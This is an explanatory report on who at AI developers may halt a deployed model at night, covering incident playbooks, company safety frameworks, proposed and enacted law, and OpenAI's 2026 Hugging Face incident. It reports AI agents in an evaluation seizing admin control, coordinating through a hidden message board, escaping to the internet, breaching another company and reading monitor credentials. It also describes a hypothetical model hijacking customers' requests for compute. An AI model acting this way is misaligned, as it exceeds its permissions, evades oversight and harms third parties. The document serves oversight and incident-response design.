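# Emergency shutdown authority at AI developers: when on-call staff may halt a deployed model without executive sign-off

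## What it means to halt a deployed model, and who can decide it

Most companies that build large AI models run them as online services. A model is deployed once people are using it, whether they are the public, paying customers or the developer's own staff. From then on, on-call responders, the engineers and security staff who take turns answering alerts, must watch it day and night. Emergency shutdown authority is their power to halt a deployed model, meaning to stop it or some part of what it does, without executive sign-off (a senior leader's prior approval).

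An on-call responder may get an alert at 3 a.m., look into it, and think the problem is real. The responder has a command that will stop the model, but the executive in charge isn't answering the phone. Unless the company has decided in advance what the responder should do in this situation, the responder has to guess.

In *Deployment corrections* (2023), a paper for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, O'Brien, Ee and Williams adapted incident-handling practice from computer security to AI models. They noted that very little public work at the time addressed what a developer should do once a dangerous model is already in use. Their incidents are hypothetical, so they illustrate how a response could run but are not evidence of how any company has behaved.

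### From alert to restoration

A developer may first learn of an incident from automatic monitoring of the model's inputs and outputs, from customer complaints, or from a news story. If the monitored signal crosses a set threshold, the software sends a page, an urgent automatic call to the on-call responder. The threshold is hard to set because, if it is too low, responders get so many false alarms that they stop treating alerts as emergencies.

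The responder then triages the alert, working out whether it is a real incident, a false alarm, or something harmless that looks like an attack, such as the company's own security test. A real incident gets a severity level, such as "critical" or "medium", that determines who is called and how fast.

The next step is to decide whether to halt anything, and how much. Escalation, passing the decision up to someone more senior, can cause delays at this step. O'Brien and colleagues describe a typical chain in which an analyst goes to the head of the security operations centre (the security team, usually staffed around the clock), who then goes to the chief information security officer, and an emergency meeting may follow.

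Execution has two parts, containment and remediation. Containment stops the harm from spreading, for instance by disabling the account of a user who is designing a pathogen with the model's help. Remediation fixes the cause, which may mean changing the model and retesting it, a process that can take a long time. Restoration comes last, and O'Brien and colleagues want the bar for it to be extremely high if the model has shown that it can cause a catastrophe.

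The time from the first harm to the halt is therefore a sum:

time to halt = detection + answering the page + triage + approval + execution

Better tools and more practice shorten every step of a shutdown except approval, which depends on a rule about who must agree. Someone has to reach the executive, explain the problem and wait while the executive thinks or calls a colleague. This might take minutes during office hours, but on nights, weekends and holidays it has no upper limit unless the company sets one. If the responder may act first, the executive still reviews the decision, but after the model is off.

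*Deployment corrections* describes several invented incidents, including one in which a language model with internet access has been on public release for a week. A user asks one running copy of the model to develop a universal antiviral drug. The copy needs more computing power, so it hacks into the channel that carries other customers' requests and replaces them with pieces of its own task. Between 1 and 2 a.m., about 15% of requests get answers unrelated to the question. Over the next hour, the share rises to about 30%.

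The developer has an automatic cut-off that disconnects all but a short list of essential customers once people mark 3% of responses unsatisfactory. But only about one bad answer in ten reaches a person who could mark it. If the limit counts all responses, 15% bad answers can produce at most 1.5% complaints, so the cut-off cannot trigger until the share of bad answers nears 30%, at around 3 a.m. The essential customers stay connected, and about 15% of their requests still get unrelated answers. By 5 a.m. the security team has concluded that someone is tampering with the requests. The chief information security officer and the chief executive are asleep. The team lead consults the company's written instructions for such incidents and shuts the model down without asking anyone, because the risk is high, the problem is large and the cause is unknown.

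The team learns only afterwards that the model itself was the intruder. If the playbook had required sign-off and the security chief had woken at seven, the essential customers would have received tampered answers for two more hours. O'Brien and colleagues also describe two other hypothetical incidents, in which the security team takes the matter to the security chief and calls an emergency meeting before the main restriction takes effect. They do not say how long these steps take.

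### The range of halts

Stopping a model on a hosted service can mean many different actions. The developer keeps the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, on servers it controls. Customers reach the model through an API, a software connection that carries requests in and answers out, and the developer can change what passes through it or what the model may do. O'Brien and colleagues sort the options into five groups.

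| Type of halt | What the developer does | What still runs |
|---|---|---|
| By user | Refuses listed accounts or internet addresses (a blocklist), or serves only approved ones (an allowlist) | Service for everyone else, or for the approved few |
| By frequency | Caps prompts per hour, calls to outside software, users or connected applications | The same functions, at a smaller scale |
| By capability | Filters outputs, shortens the text the model can take in at once, resets long sessions, ends customers' ability to retrain it, or stops it from setting itself new tasks | Whatever the limits leave |
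| By use | Bans high-stakes applications, offers a narrower version, or cuts off tools such as web browsing | Uses outside the ban |
| Full shutdown | Withdraws the model from everyone, cuts power to the machines, deletes it, or bars its return until an independent review | Nothing |

Every option above the last row is a partial restriction, a halt that leaves some of the service running. A responder with the right tools can quickly block an account, lower a cap or disconnect web browsing, but training a dangerous skill out of the model is slow and has to come later. A ban on high-stakes uses works only if the developer knows who its customers are and what they do with the model. Deletion is a poor choice for on-call staff because nobody can undo it, and refusing all requests will normally stop the harm just as well. Cutting the power makes more sense when the responder no longer trusts the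 software that is supposed to refuse requests, which might well happen if the model has hacked its own request channel.

Rollback replaces the current version of a model with an earlier one, which is a step between a partial restriction and a full shutdown. In one hypothetical example from O'Brien and colleagues, there is evidence that someone is using a model to design a new pathogen. The developer keeps safety-critical customers on the current model and moves everyone else to the previous generation until it has fixed the problem. Rollback only helps if the older version lacks the flaw. After the night-time incident above, the fictional developer refuses to restore any earlier model until it has checked whether that model could do the same thing.

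The argument for partial restrictions is that they do less damage than a full shutdown, so a responder can use them on weaker evidence. A full shutdown can break the products that customers have built on the model, and O'Brien and colleagues think this could lead to deaths in some industries. They advise developers to agree with such customers beforehand on a fallback, which could be an older model, ordinary software or human operators. They note that Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days, before many other products depended on either. They worry that companies will hesitate more to withdraw models that customers rely on.

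However, a narrow halt only works if the responder knows roughly what is going wrong. Otherwise, it may look careful but leave running whatever is causing the harm. In the night-time incident, the essential customers kept their access and kept getting bad answers. In another scenario, attackers use a leaked rival model to get around a developer's filters. The developer considers keeping its trusted customers connected, but removes all access after realising that the attackers could break into those accounts too.

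None of this works on weights that the developer has released. Anyone who downloads them can run the model on their own machines without going through the developer's servers. The developer can take down the download page and delete its own copy, but people can still run the copies they have. O'Brien and colleagues call their restrictions "largely unenforceable" for open-source models and leave such models out of their framework. The same problem arises if the weights are stolen or leaked. If a partner company holds a copy or a cloud provider runs the machines, a halt may need their help, which the developer should arrange before an incident.

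### Having the means and having permission

An engineer with administrator access often has the technical means to stop a model, even without permission to do so. Permission is a clear statement that the decision belongs to that person. A company sets out its decision rights by writing such statements down.

The permission to halt a model and the technical ability to do it can belong to different people. If the policy lets a security lead stop the model but only the infrastructure team can run the command, the permission is worth very little when nobody on that team is awake. A responder who has the ability but no clear permission is probably in a more uncomfortable position. They could end the incident in a minute, but don't know whether doing so would count as good judgement or as taking down the company's main product without approval. Appointing an incident commander, who directs the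 response whatever their usual rank, gives everyone someone to turn to, but it doesn't settle who may halt the model unless the commander's powers include doing so.

O'Brien and colleagues want response plans to tell staff which decisions are "theirs to make", and they want operators to train on those plans. They add in a footnote that the plan should cover the chain of command for times when the top decision-makers are unavailable. That unavailability is most of the problem when an incident happens at 3 a.m., and one way to deal with it is to include clauses for off-hours incidents.

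A service contract may promise customers that the model will be available for some minimum share of the time, so a responder with the employer's full permission to halt it could still put the company in breach. O'Brien and colleagues recommend that contracts list these restrictions as allowed actions and exempt them from the availability promise, partly so that nobody feels pressured to switch a dangerous model back on too soon.

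### Four ways to grant the authority

O'Brien and colleagues put the question of how a developer should divide the authority to halt a model outside the scope of their paper. They ask developers to consider how much to automate, how many people should share that authority, and how binding the rules should be. Combining those choices gives four basic arrangements, which differ most clearly in what happens when no executive answers.

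Under an ask-first rule, the model keeps running until someone with authority approves a halt. That person can see consequences of a shutdown that the responder can't, such as the effect on a hospital that depends on the service. But if they don't answer the phone, the model keeps running even though nobody has decided that it should.

A company can instead permit the responder to stop the model and leave the decision to their judgement. The standard example is Toyota's Andon cord, which any operator on the production line could pull to pause production. O'Brien and colleagues report that Amazon copied the idea in customer service, where support agents can pull a product from sale after reports of defects. This permission removes the wait for approval, but it doesn't require anyone to act, so a junior engineer who expects blame for a needless stop may still delay.

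A pause-by-default rule deals with that hesitation by making the stop a duty. Responders must stop the activity unless they can show within a set time that the alarm is false. OpenAI's 30-minute rule of 2026 is an example. The activity also stops if nobody answers the alarm in that time. Responders no longer have to prove that something is wrong, which is often impossible in the time available. However, the rule depends heavily on the quality of the alarms, because each one that nobody can explain in time interrupts the activity.

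In the last arrangement, the system stops itself and staff review the stop afterwards. O'Brien and colleagues favour this where a human would be too slow. A halt cannot take back a pathogen design once a user has received it, or model weights once they have been stolen. But an automatic stop only covers dangers that someone foresaw and set a threshold for, so O'Brien and colleagues also want a manual trigger for cases where something is plainly wrong but no threshold has been crossed.

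It makes sense for a developer to mix these arrangements. Software might block a suspicious account automatically, a responder might be free to cut off the model's web browsing, and a full shutdown might require a call to an executive, who must answer within a set time. The person who stopped the model doesn't have to be the one with authority to restart it. Restarting is rarely as urgent as stopping, so there is much less reason to let anyone do it without approval.

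### When leadership decides to pause

News reports use "pause" for both emergency halts and decisions that executives make over days or weeks. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay describing several of these slower decisions. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes him as writing that the company had "recently paused the general release of new frontier models" until it could improve its misuse classifiers, the programs that detect harmful use. Amodei also wrote that Anthropic had limited its own staff's use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring.

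Another decision concerned training, and some coverage confused it with the release pause. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* distinguishes the two, reporting that the six-week delay, from November to January, applied to the early training of the next model.

Anthropic did not withdraw any models from its customers. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that the training delay left the company's current models available. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, Amodei called the delay proactive and said that no safety or security incident had triggered it; the company could extend it in January. The limit on staff use comes closest to a halt, because a model that employees use is a deployed model, but Anthropic was holding back a wider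 internal rollout, and no on-call responder was waiting for executive approval.

*Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post from Tech Trenches, argues that outsiders cannot check the training delay because only Anthropic knew the original date. It also claims that the company disclosed the delay in a stock-market filing on 26 October and still released new versions of two models on 9 November. If the blog is right about the filing, Anthropic's leaders made the training decision at least five weeks before the essay appeared.

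## What playbooks, company policies and laws say about who may stop a model

Anthropic's executives made the decisions that Amodei described, but an on-call responder at 3 a.m. needs to know whether they can act without an executive. An incident playbook, the company's safety policy or a law should settle this, though most of these documents are much clearer about what a company should be able to stop than about which employee may stop it.

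### The incident commander's row

The Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), a guide for security teams, gives the most direct answer in one row of a table. The coalition is a project of OASIS, which publishes technical standards, and companies do not have to follow its advice.

The table is a RACI matrix, which lists who is responsible for each task, who is accountable for it, whom to consult and whom to inform. For the task "Take Model Offline", an AI or machine-learning engineer is responsible and the incident commander is accountable. The legal and compliance team is consulted, and the communications team is informed. The table has no column for executives.

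In another table, the coalition defines "accountable" as "Ultimate authority and decision-maker". This most naturally means that the incident commander decides, an engineer runs the command, and neither has to reach an executive first.

Relying on that reading alone would be risky, because the coalition offers the matrix as an example for companies to adapt. Executives are also missing from every other row, including the one on public statements, which they would normally want to see, so their absence may just be a simplification. The matrix doesn't specify what happens if an executive calls in and objects.

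The C for the legal team could also delay a shutdown at night. The lawyers only need to hear about it when the commander declares an incident, but they get a say before the model goes offline. If that means someone must speak to a lawyer first, one who is asleep can block the halt just as a sleeping executive would. A company could avoid this by specifying that the commander should call the legal team but needn't wait for an answer.

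The matrix also requires a commander, who is accountable even for declaring an incident. On a weekend, the only person awake may be the engineer who got the page. The simplest fix is to make the first responder acting commander until someone more senior takes over.

The Coalition for Secure AI leaves each company to decide who has the authority to stop a model. In its preparation checklist, it tells companies to define "roles, authorities, and decision thresholds". Its first example of an AI policy to set is who may deploy new model weights, but it gives no corresponding example for withdrawing them. In its list of lessons to draw after an incident, it does advise companies to "clarify authority to disable/rollback". OpenAI's plan to clarify its decision rights in 2026 also followed an incident.

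Two of the sample playbooks go further, with no approval step before containment. They are workflows written in code, which a team can run by hand or automatically. The first deals with prompt injection, in which an attacker slips the model instructions that it shouldn't follow. If the instructions came from a user, the workflow suspends that user's session and alerts a person to review it. If they are in the settings of an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks using software tools, the workflow takes the agent offline and then alerts the security operations centre. The second deals with attacks on an agent's stored memory and isolates the session before alerting the response team. Skipping approval seems reasonable for a single session or agent, where a mistake is easy to reverse.

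Whoever controls severity levels can also influence whether a model is halted. In a matrix for security operations centres, the coalition makes product managers accountable for the severity, impact and priority scores attached to a playbook, while the security team does the scoring. Product managers probably know best how an outage would affect customers. But if a low score means nobody is called, people whose job is to keep the product running have some control over whether anyone considers stopping it.

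The coalition also wants teams to make forensic copies before containment and to consider the business impact of their actions. Investigators need good records because they can't count on a model to give the same answer if they rerun a conversation. But copying takes time, and some halts don't destroy anything. Refusing new requests leaves the weights and existing logs intact, whereas wiping an agent's memory could erase the only trace of an attack. A sensible overnight rule would be to block requests first, then make copies, and leave any deletion for later.

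### What *Deployment corrections* asks of decision-makers

O'Brien and colleagues let each developer decide who should hold decision-making authority, but they say the response plan should define it so that restrictions are "executed when needed but otherwise do not happen".

If only the chief executive can order a halt, there will be few needless stops but probably some very late ones. Few stops will be late if any engineer can shut down everything on a hunch, but more will probably be needless. Letting junior staff order only the gentler restrictions would reduce both risks.

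O'Brien and colleagues also want one clear owner for the whole process. They suggest the security operations centre, though the trust and safety team, which handles abuse and harmful content, could do much of the work. They say the plan should state when to tell senior executives about an incident and what evidence justifies a manual halt.

O'Brien and colleagues want staff to train for incidents that nobody has predicted by learning general severity thresholds, when to escalate, and which temporary measures to use during an investigation. The temporary measures may be the most useful part for on-call staff, who could cap traffic or disconnect a tool.

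There is only a little real-world evidence that such preparation speeds up approval. O'Brien and colleagues cite Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, who said that preparation helped minimise red tape when the company repaired its Bing chatbot after user complaints. The example is relevant because Bing was a public product, but it is an executive's account of his own company and concerns a repair rather than a shutdown.

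Executives also have commercial reasons to hesitate before ordering an emergency shutdown. Customers may switch to a competitor if their applications break, and a cautious company may fall behind less careful rivals. O'Brien and colleagues think regulation, industry standards or financial incentives may have to offset these pressures, and that penalties for ignoring a response plan could make it more binding. The pressures probably affect executives more than security analysts, which is an argument for letting the analysts act. But someone who doesn't feel the commercial cost may underestimate it.

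### Company safety frameworks

The large AI developers publish safety frameworks that describe which dangerous abilities they test for and how they will respond if they find any. The 2025 versions mostly dealt with whether to release a model, a decision executives can consider over days or weeks. Developers revise the frameworks often, and later versions may assign decisions differently.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 left final decisions to the chief executive or a designee, after advice from an internal safety group. Under the May 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and a "Responsible Scaling Officer" made the main decisions about deployment. Google DeepMind's framework of February 2025 sent response plans to corporate governance bodies for approval. In the same month, Meta's framework gave release decisions to a leadership team, and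 Microsoft's gave them to executive officers or their delegates. Amazon promised not to deploy models that exceeded its risk thresholds without appropriate safeguards, but that promise doesn't specify who may enforce it at night.

Anthropic's and xAI's policies came closer to addressing emergencies. Anthropic's policy committed it to preparing and rehearsing incident procedures, including restricting access to a deployed model in a safety emergency that it couldn't handle any other way. xAI's Risk Management Framework of August 2025 listed a temporary full shutdown as a response if leaving a system running would make a catastrophe materially more likely. But both documents assigned these actions to the company as a whole, and xAI's framework didn't specify whether an engineer could order a shutdown.

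Despite these omissions, a developer may have an internal playbook with names and telephone numbers, and there are good security reasons not to publish it. But outsiders can't tell who has the authority to stop a model or whether that has changed.

### Clauses for nights and weekends

Microsoft mentioned delegates in connection with releases, but they are also useful for shutdowns because a company can choose one who will be awake. A response plan's off-hours clause applies when the usual decision-maker may be hard to reach. It can appoint deputies, move authority between offices, or set a time limit after which the responder no longer has to wait.

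With deputies, the delay depends on how the responder contacts them. If there are three possible approvers and the responder gives each of them ten minutes in turn, the calls can hold up a halt for half an hour. Paging all three at once reduces this to ten minutes. Suppose each has an even chance of answering within that time, and their chances are independent. The probability that nobody answers is

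1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/8.

The real figure would probably be worse, since one holiday or network failure can put all three out of reach. So a list of deputies still needs a rule for when nobody on it can be reached. The deputies also need the same power as the person they replace, because a deputy who can only pass on a message adds another call.

A company with offices in San Francisco, London and Singapore can schedule shifts so that staff in one office are at work during most of the night in another. But whoever is on shift also needs the authority to halt the model. If only an executive in San Francisco can approve a halt, staff in London may detect a problem sooner, but approval will take as long as before. The company also still needs weekend cover, and staff can lose track of a developing incident at each handover.

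A time limit is the only one of these clauses that puts a ceiling on the approval step:

approval time = the smaller of the executive's decision time and the time limit

If the clause applies only when the approver is "unreachable", it stops applying as soon as an executive picks up and asks for time to think. "Has not decided" is a better trigger. The company also has to choose when the time limit starts. Triage uses up some of the time if it starts with the page, but if it starts with the first call to the approver, a nervous responder can delay the process by putting off the call.

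The clause must also cover what happens when the time runs out. The responder might then be allowed to halt the model, or required to, as under a pause-by-default rule.

Restarting a model needs a separate rule from stopping it. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends a gradual return to service, with approval from leadership at key stages. O'Brien and colleagues would ideally involve outside auditors and testers as well. They point to the COVID-19 pandemic, when AstraZeneca, Johnson & Johnson and Eli Lilly paused medical trials after participants fell ill, whether or not the treatment was the cause. Either the company or an independent safety board could call for a pause. Restarting required an investigation and a recommendation from the board, which regulators then reviewed. AstraZeneca needed approval from regulators in five countries to continue one of its trials.

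O'Brien and colleagues admit that this process can be cumbersome and that the case was controversial, but it is a real example of a system in which stopping takes fewer approvals than restarting. Software hosting systems often restart a failed program automatically, so a halt needs a lock that keeps the model off until someone with the authority to restart it removes the lock.

The table below combines these clauses. It is an illustration and not any company's policy, and the time limits are arbitrary.

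| Severity | Action | Who may order it at night | Who must be told |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low: one account is misusing the model | Block the account | Any on-call responder, or software | Security team, by the next working day |
| Medium: one tool or function is causing harm | Disconnect the tool or cap its use | Any on-call responder | Incident commander, at once |
| High: harm is spreading and an earlier version is known to be safe | Rollback | Incident commander | Security chief, legal team and affected customers, at once |
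| Critical: severe harm is likely, or the cause of serious harm is unknown | Full shutdown | Security chief; the incident commander if the chief has not decided within 10 minutes | Chief executive, safety-critical customers, government contacts and computing suppliers, at once |

The list of people to tell in the last row draws on the night-time incident in *Deployment corrections*, where the security team also alerts government contacts and the developer's computing suppliers. The ten-minute wait is a compromise, and a developer worried about irreversible harm, such as the theft of its model weights, might let the commander act immediately and call the security chief afterwards.

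### The AI Kill Switch Act

U.S. Congress' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill to amend the Homeland Security Act, would require developers to have a means of stopping their models and would authorize an official to order a stop. It does not include protection for an employee who stops a model.

The AI kill switch bill, sponsored by Ted Lieu, a Democrat from California, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican from Texas, was introduced in the House on 23 July 2026, according to U.S. Congress records. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reported on 26 November that the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected caucus chair, wanted Congress to pass it before the session ends in early January. There is interest in both parties, but the law firm Crowell & Moring warns in *Priorities And Prospects For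 AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) that divided government makes the scope and timing of any AI law uncertain.

The bill would cover AI systems whose development used more than $100 million of computing power at US cloud prices. It would apply only if the company also offers the system to outsiders and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. These limits would exclude most AI companies, though the Department of Homeland Security could change the definitions.

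Within 90 days of the bill becoming law, the department would have to require covered companies to keep the technical ability to stop a model from answering, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts and shut it down. It would also have to consider requiring gentler measures, such as slowing the model, disabling an ability or moving customers to an earlier version. The bill calls this a "graduated deployment-corrections framework", and it closely matches the range of restrictions O'Brien and colleagues proposed in 2023.

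The bill would also let the Secretary of Homeland Security, working through the department's cybersecurity agency, order a company to act. The secretary would first have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence and determine that a "covered incident" had occurred. Covered incidents include a model sabotaging a lawful instruction to shut down, hiding its actions from monitoring, or behaving in an unintended way that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million in economic damage. They also include a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the model pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

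Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that the department would get no direct access to the company's servers, so the company's own staff would have to carry out the order. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force in the meantime. If the department didn't answer within five days, the request would count as refused. Breaking an emergency order could cost up to $20 million a day, ten times the maximum for other violations.

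In a statement from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, the bill's supporters call for "clear authority and process" for the federal government to shut down rogue models. The bill does not assign the shutdown to a particular role inside the company or set a time within which staff must be able to complete it. A company could apparently satisfy the requirement for a "technical capability" with a working switch that only its chief executive may use. The department would also have 180 days to publish voluntary standards for shutting down models, which would be a natural place for advice on who may order a shutdown.

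The emergency power also wouldn't help much in the first hours of an incident. The company would have 15 days to report the incident, and the secretary could act only after consulting two other officials and deciding that an incident had already occurred. In the invented incident with the antiviral drug, the security team shut the model down about four hours after the first bad answers. A federal order would be unlikely to arrive sooner, so the on-call staff would still have to make the first decision.

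The bill also excludes incidents that happen during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses. Without the exclusion, a company that provoked bad behaviour in a test would have created an incident to report. But the exclusion may also cover the kind of case that drew attention to the bill. According to Broadband Breakfast, the sponsors introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed that an agent built on its models had breached the AI platform Hugging Face. That breach began during an internal evaluation and involved a model that OpenAI had not released. The breach can't have been the original reason for the bill, since a draft was already dated 13 July.

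Lawyers could dispute whether the exclusion covers such a breach. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and an agent that breaks into another company's systems has presumably left one. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", so a developer could claim the test was still under way. The requirement that the company offer the technology to outsiders creates a separate problem for unreleased models. If the developer won both arguments, the incident would fall outside the bill, and the decision to stop would depend entirely on the company's own rules.

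### European and Californian law

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those used for recruitment, to design them so that the people overseeing them can interrupt their operation with a "stop" button or a similar procedure. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

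Together, these articles come closer than the American bill to giving someone on shift the power to stop a system. However, that person normally works for the organisation using the system. A recruiter who distrusts a hiring tool could stop using it at one employer, while other employers kept using it. The articles give no such authority to the developer's on-call engineer, who might be able to stop the underlying model for everyone.

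Article 93 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose AI model, the kind behind most chatbots. The Commission can fine a provider that doesn't comply. The article has no rule on whether a provider's on-call staff may halt a model. The EU's rules for automated stock trading deal more directly with emergencies, since they require trading firms to be able to cancel all their unexecuted orders immediately.

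California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework that includes how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents. They must report such incidents to the state within 15 days, or alert an authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law does not require developers to have a way to stop a model or to obey an official's order to stop one. An earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to be able to shut their models down, but the governor vetoed it in 2024.

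SB 53 bars developers from punishing employees whose jobs involve managing the risk of critical safety incidents for reporting a serious danger to the authorities or to a manager. The protection covers only reporting, so an engineer who shut down a model and then told a manager why might not be protected for the shutdown. The EU's AI Act has a similar limit, because it extends existing whistleblower protection to people who report breaches of the Act.

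Congress may replace parts of California's law. The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill from July 2026, would require companies that train frontier models to write plans for managing severe risks, report safety incidents and submit to outside review. The office of Lori Trahan, one of its sponsors, said the bill would bring the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois under federal law (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The version she and Jay Obernolte introduced would stop states from adding new obligations in these areas. In November, according to Broadband Breakfast, Trahan published an outline that would let more protective state laws survive, but she had not yet published the text of a revised bill.

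The government could require AI developers to have a plan that says who may stop a model, without choosing the person itself. O'Brien and colleagues mention American precedents, including a Federal Trade Commission rule that requires financial companies to have a written plan for security incidents. The plan must also define levels of decision-making authority. A similar requirement in an AI law would oblige each developer to name the role that can halt a model and to provide for nights and weekends.

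Protecting that employee would still require a separate provision. Obernolte's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Lieu cosponsors, went to a House committee in May 2025. By late November 2026, the committee had not held a markup, the session where members amend a bill and vote on whether to advance it.

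## OpenAI in 2026: an on-call decision to continue, and the 30-minute rule

In the summer of 2026, no law specified who at OpenAI could stop a model, so that depended on the company's own procedures. In July, AI agents in an internal test of hacking ability reached systems outside the company, including those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's security tools had raised an alert two weeks before the Hugging Face breach began, but on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop.

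Most of the public evidence about these decisions comes from the *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), which OpenAI published on 26 August. The agents ran on two models. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest came from GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sold to customers, though the test copies had fewer safeguards. The evidence is therefore about stopping a test rather than a deployed model, but the responders still had to decide at a weekend, with incomplete information, whether to interrupt something their company wanted to keep running.

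### The advice to continue on 27 June

On Saturday 27 June, a security monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual network activity among its research systems. Responders traced it to ExploitGym, a test of whether models can find and exploit security weaknesses. They also found that agents in the test were passing messages to one another through an internal service the company had provided for another purpose. The on-call staff then advised that the run didn't need to stop.

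OpenAI covers this advice in one sentence. It doesn't say why the staff gave the advice, who received it, or whether the staff could have stopped the run without asking anyone. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complains that the report includes essentially none of the employees' reasoning. This is a serious gap because OpenAI needed to change its decision rights if the staff wanted to stop the run but lacked permission, whereas clearer decision rights would have made no difference if they had permission and saw no need to use it.

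OpenAI's wording suggests that the responders saw no need for a shutdown. In ordinary security work, an alert traced to the company's own security test is usually harmless. Models are supposed to attack software in ExploitGym, so signs of an attack may have looked like the test working normally. But the agents were supposed to attack practice targets, not the systems that ran the test. The responders had traced the activity to the test without establishing that it was safe.

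They also didn't know that agents had gained administrator-level control of the shared service late on 26 June, because OpenAI only found the evidence on 5 July. The agents used that control for another week. Stopping the run on 27 June would probably have ended this sooner. It might not have prevented the Hugging Face breach, since the agents later got out through a different weakness. To prevent the breach, someone would also have had to ask why agents in separate tests were working together.

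### The repair and restart in early July

Late on 4 July, a Saturday and a US public holiday, heavy traffic from the agents knocked out the shared service. Monitoring raised an alert on 5 July, and the responders dealing with the outage found signs of the administrator-level control and opened a security incident. Later that day, OpenAI took the service offline, preserved its storage for investigators and revoked the agents' credentials. A rebuilt version was running by 01:16 UTC on 6 July, about five and a half hours after the incident was opened, according to OpenAI's timeline.

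OpenAI responded quickly to a security fault in one service. It closed the weakness it had found, reported it to the software's developer and resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July. Just after midnight UTC on 8 July, agents reached the internet again.

*The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI's blog post accompanying the technical report, says that an internal team had noticed an agent using the improvised message board in late May and had also seen cases of forbidden internet access. But the leaders responsible for the 5 July response didn't know that the message board existed or understand the significance of the agents' communication.

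Metz and Stone reported for Bloomberg, in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner*, that OpenAI knew in late May that its models were reaching the internet. One team did know then, but the people who led the response in July apparently did not.

The leaders could also have learned this from the on-call staff, who had found the message board on 27 June, eight days before the new incident. If the leaders directing the next response still didn't know about it on 5 July, the on-call staff's finding had apparently not reached them. OpenAI doesn't explain how this happened. One possibility is that a decision to continue leaves less of a record than a decision to stop, because people ask questions when a test goes down, while a responder who lets it run can just close the alert.

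OpenAI also doesn't identify who approved the restart or what they had to show first. The repairs fixed the weakness that responders had found, and rebuilding the service happened to erase the message board, but neither changed the agents' tendency to look for another way out. Deciding that a system is ready to restart requires an explanation of what went wrong, and on 7 July OpenAI had explained only the software fault.

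### Ten days to stop everything

The agents broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI asked it the next day, as a customer, whether OpenAI's data was affected. Neither company had yet connected the breach to OpenAI's tests.

At 12:03 UTC on Sunday 19 July (5:03 a.m. at OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters), OpenAI's monitoring tool raised a new alert about unusual activity in its research systems. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37 UTC, 5 hours and 34 minutes later.

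During those hours, the agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alert. They also gained full control of a server. An agent completed the test's hacking challenge three minutes before the responders began stopping the runs.

OpenAI doesn't break down the five and a half hours, so outsiders can't tell how much was spent answering the alert, investigating it or getting approval. All three alerts came on a weekend, but OpenAI doesn't blame the weekend for the delay or for the earlier decisions. It also doesn't say where the responders were, so 5 a.m. in San Francisco may have been the middle of someone's shift elsewhere.

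The responders acted before they had proof of harm to outsiders. They found the link to Hugging Face on 20 July, after they had begun stopping the test. But stopping everything that used the research model or related models took much longer.

| Date | What OpenAI stopped |
|---|---|
| 19 July | Began stopping the active ExploitGym runs |
| 20 July | Blocked anyone from starting the test again |
| By 23 July | Reported that it had shut down all work using the research model's family, and locked down the weights |
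| 25 July | Stopped all training and use of the research model and of models derived from it |
| 29 July | Found and shut down one more little-used version from the same family |

The last entry came six days after OpenAI thought it had shut the family down. OpenAI doesn't report any harm from the leftover version, but its discovery shows that responders with the authority to halt a model can only stop the copies they know about. A large developer may have many saved versions of a model running in different experiments. OpenAI has since started building a tool that finds and halts evaluations across the company by the type of work, agent or test.

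In a 10 August letter, Rep. Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, asked OpenAI when it had "fully" stopped the agent (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026). The technical report supports several answers. Someone worried about the attack would probably choose 19 or 20 July, but the date would be 29 July for someone worried about the model.

### What the 30-minute rule requires

OpenAI's tests in July ran without its chain-of-thought monitors, which are programs that read a model's written reasoning and its actions for signs of misbehaviour. It has since extended these monitors to much more of its research and connected them to a system for alerting staff. The 30-minute rule is part of that system. As OpenAI set it out in August, it works like this:

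| Situation | What OpenAI expects to happen |
|---|---|
| Concerning activity comes to light | The system notifies security and research staff, with a goal of doing so within 30 minutes |
| The alert is among the most severe, for instance because a model has broken a critical security boundary | The system pages responders at any hour of any day |
| A paged responder wants to end the experiment | The responder has the option to do so |
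| The safety, security and research teams can't conclusively determine within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive | OpenAI expects those teams to pause the activity |
| Nobody answers the page | OpenAI was still building a way to end the evaluation automatically |

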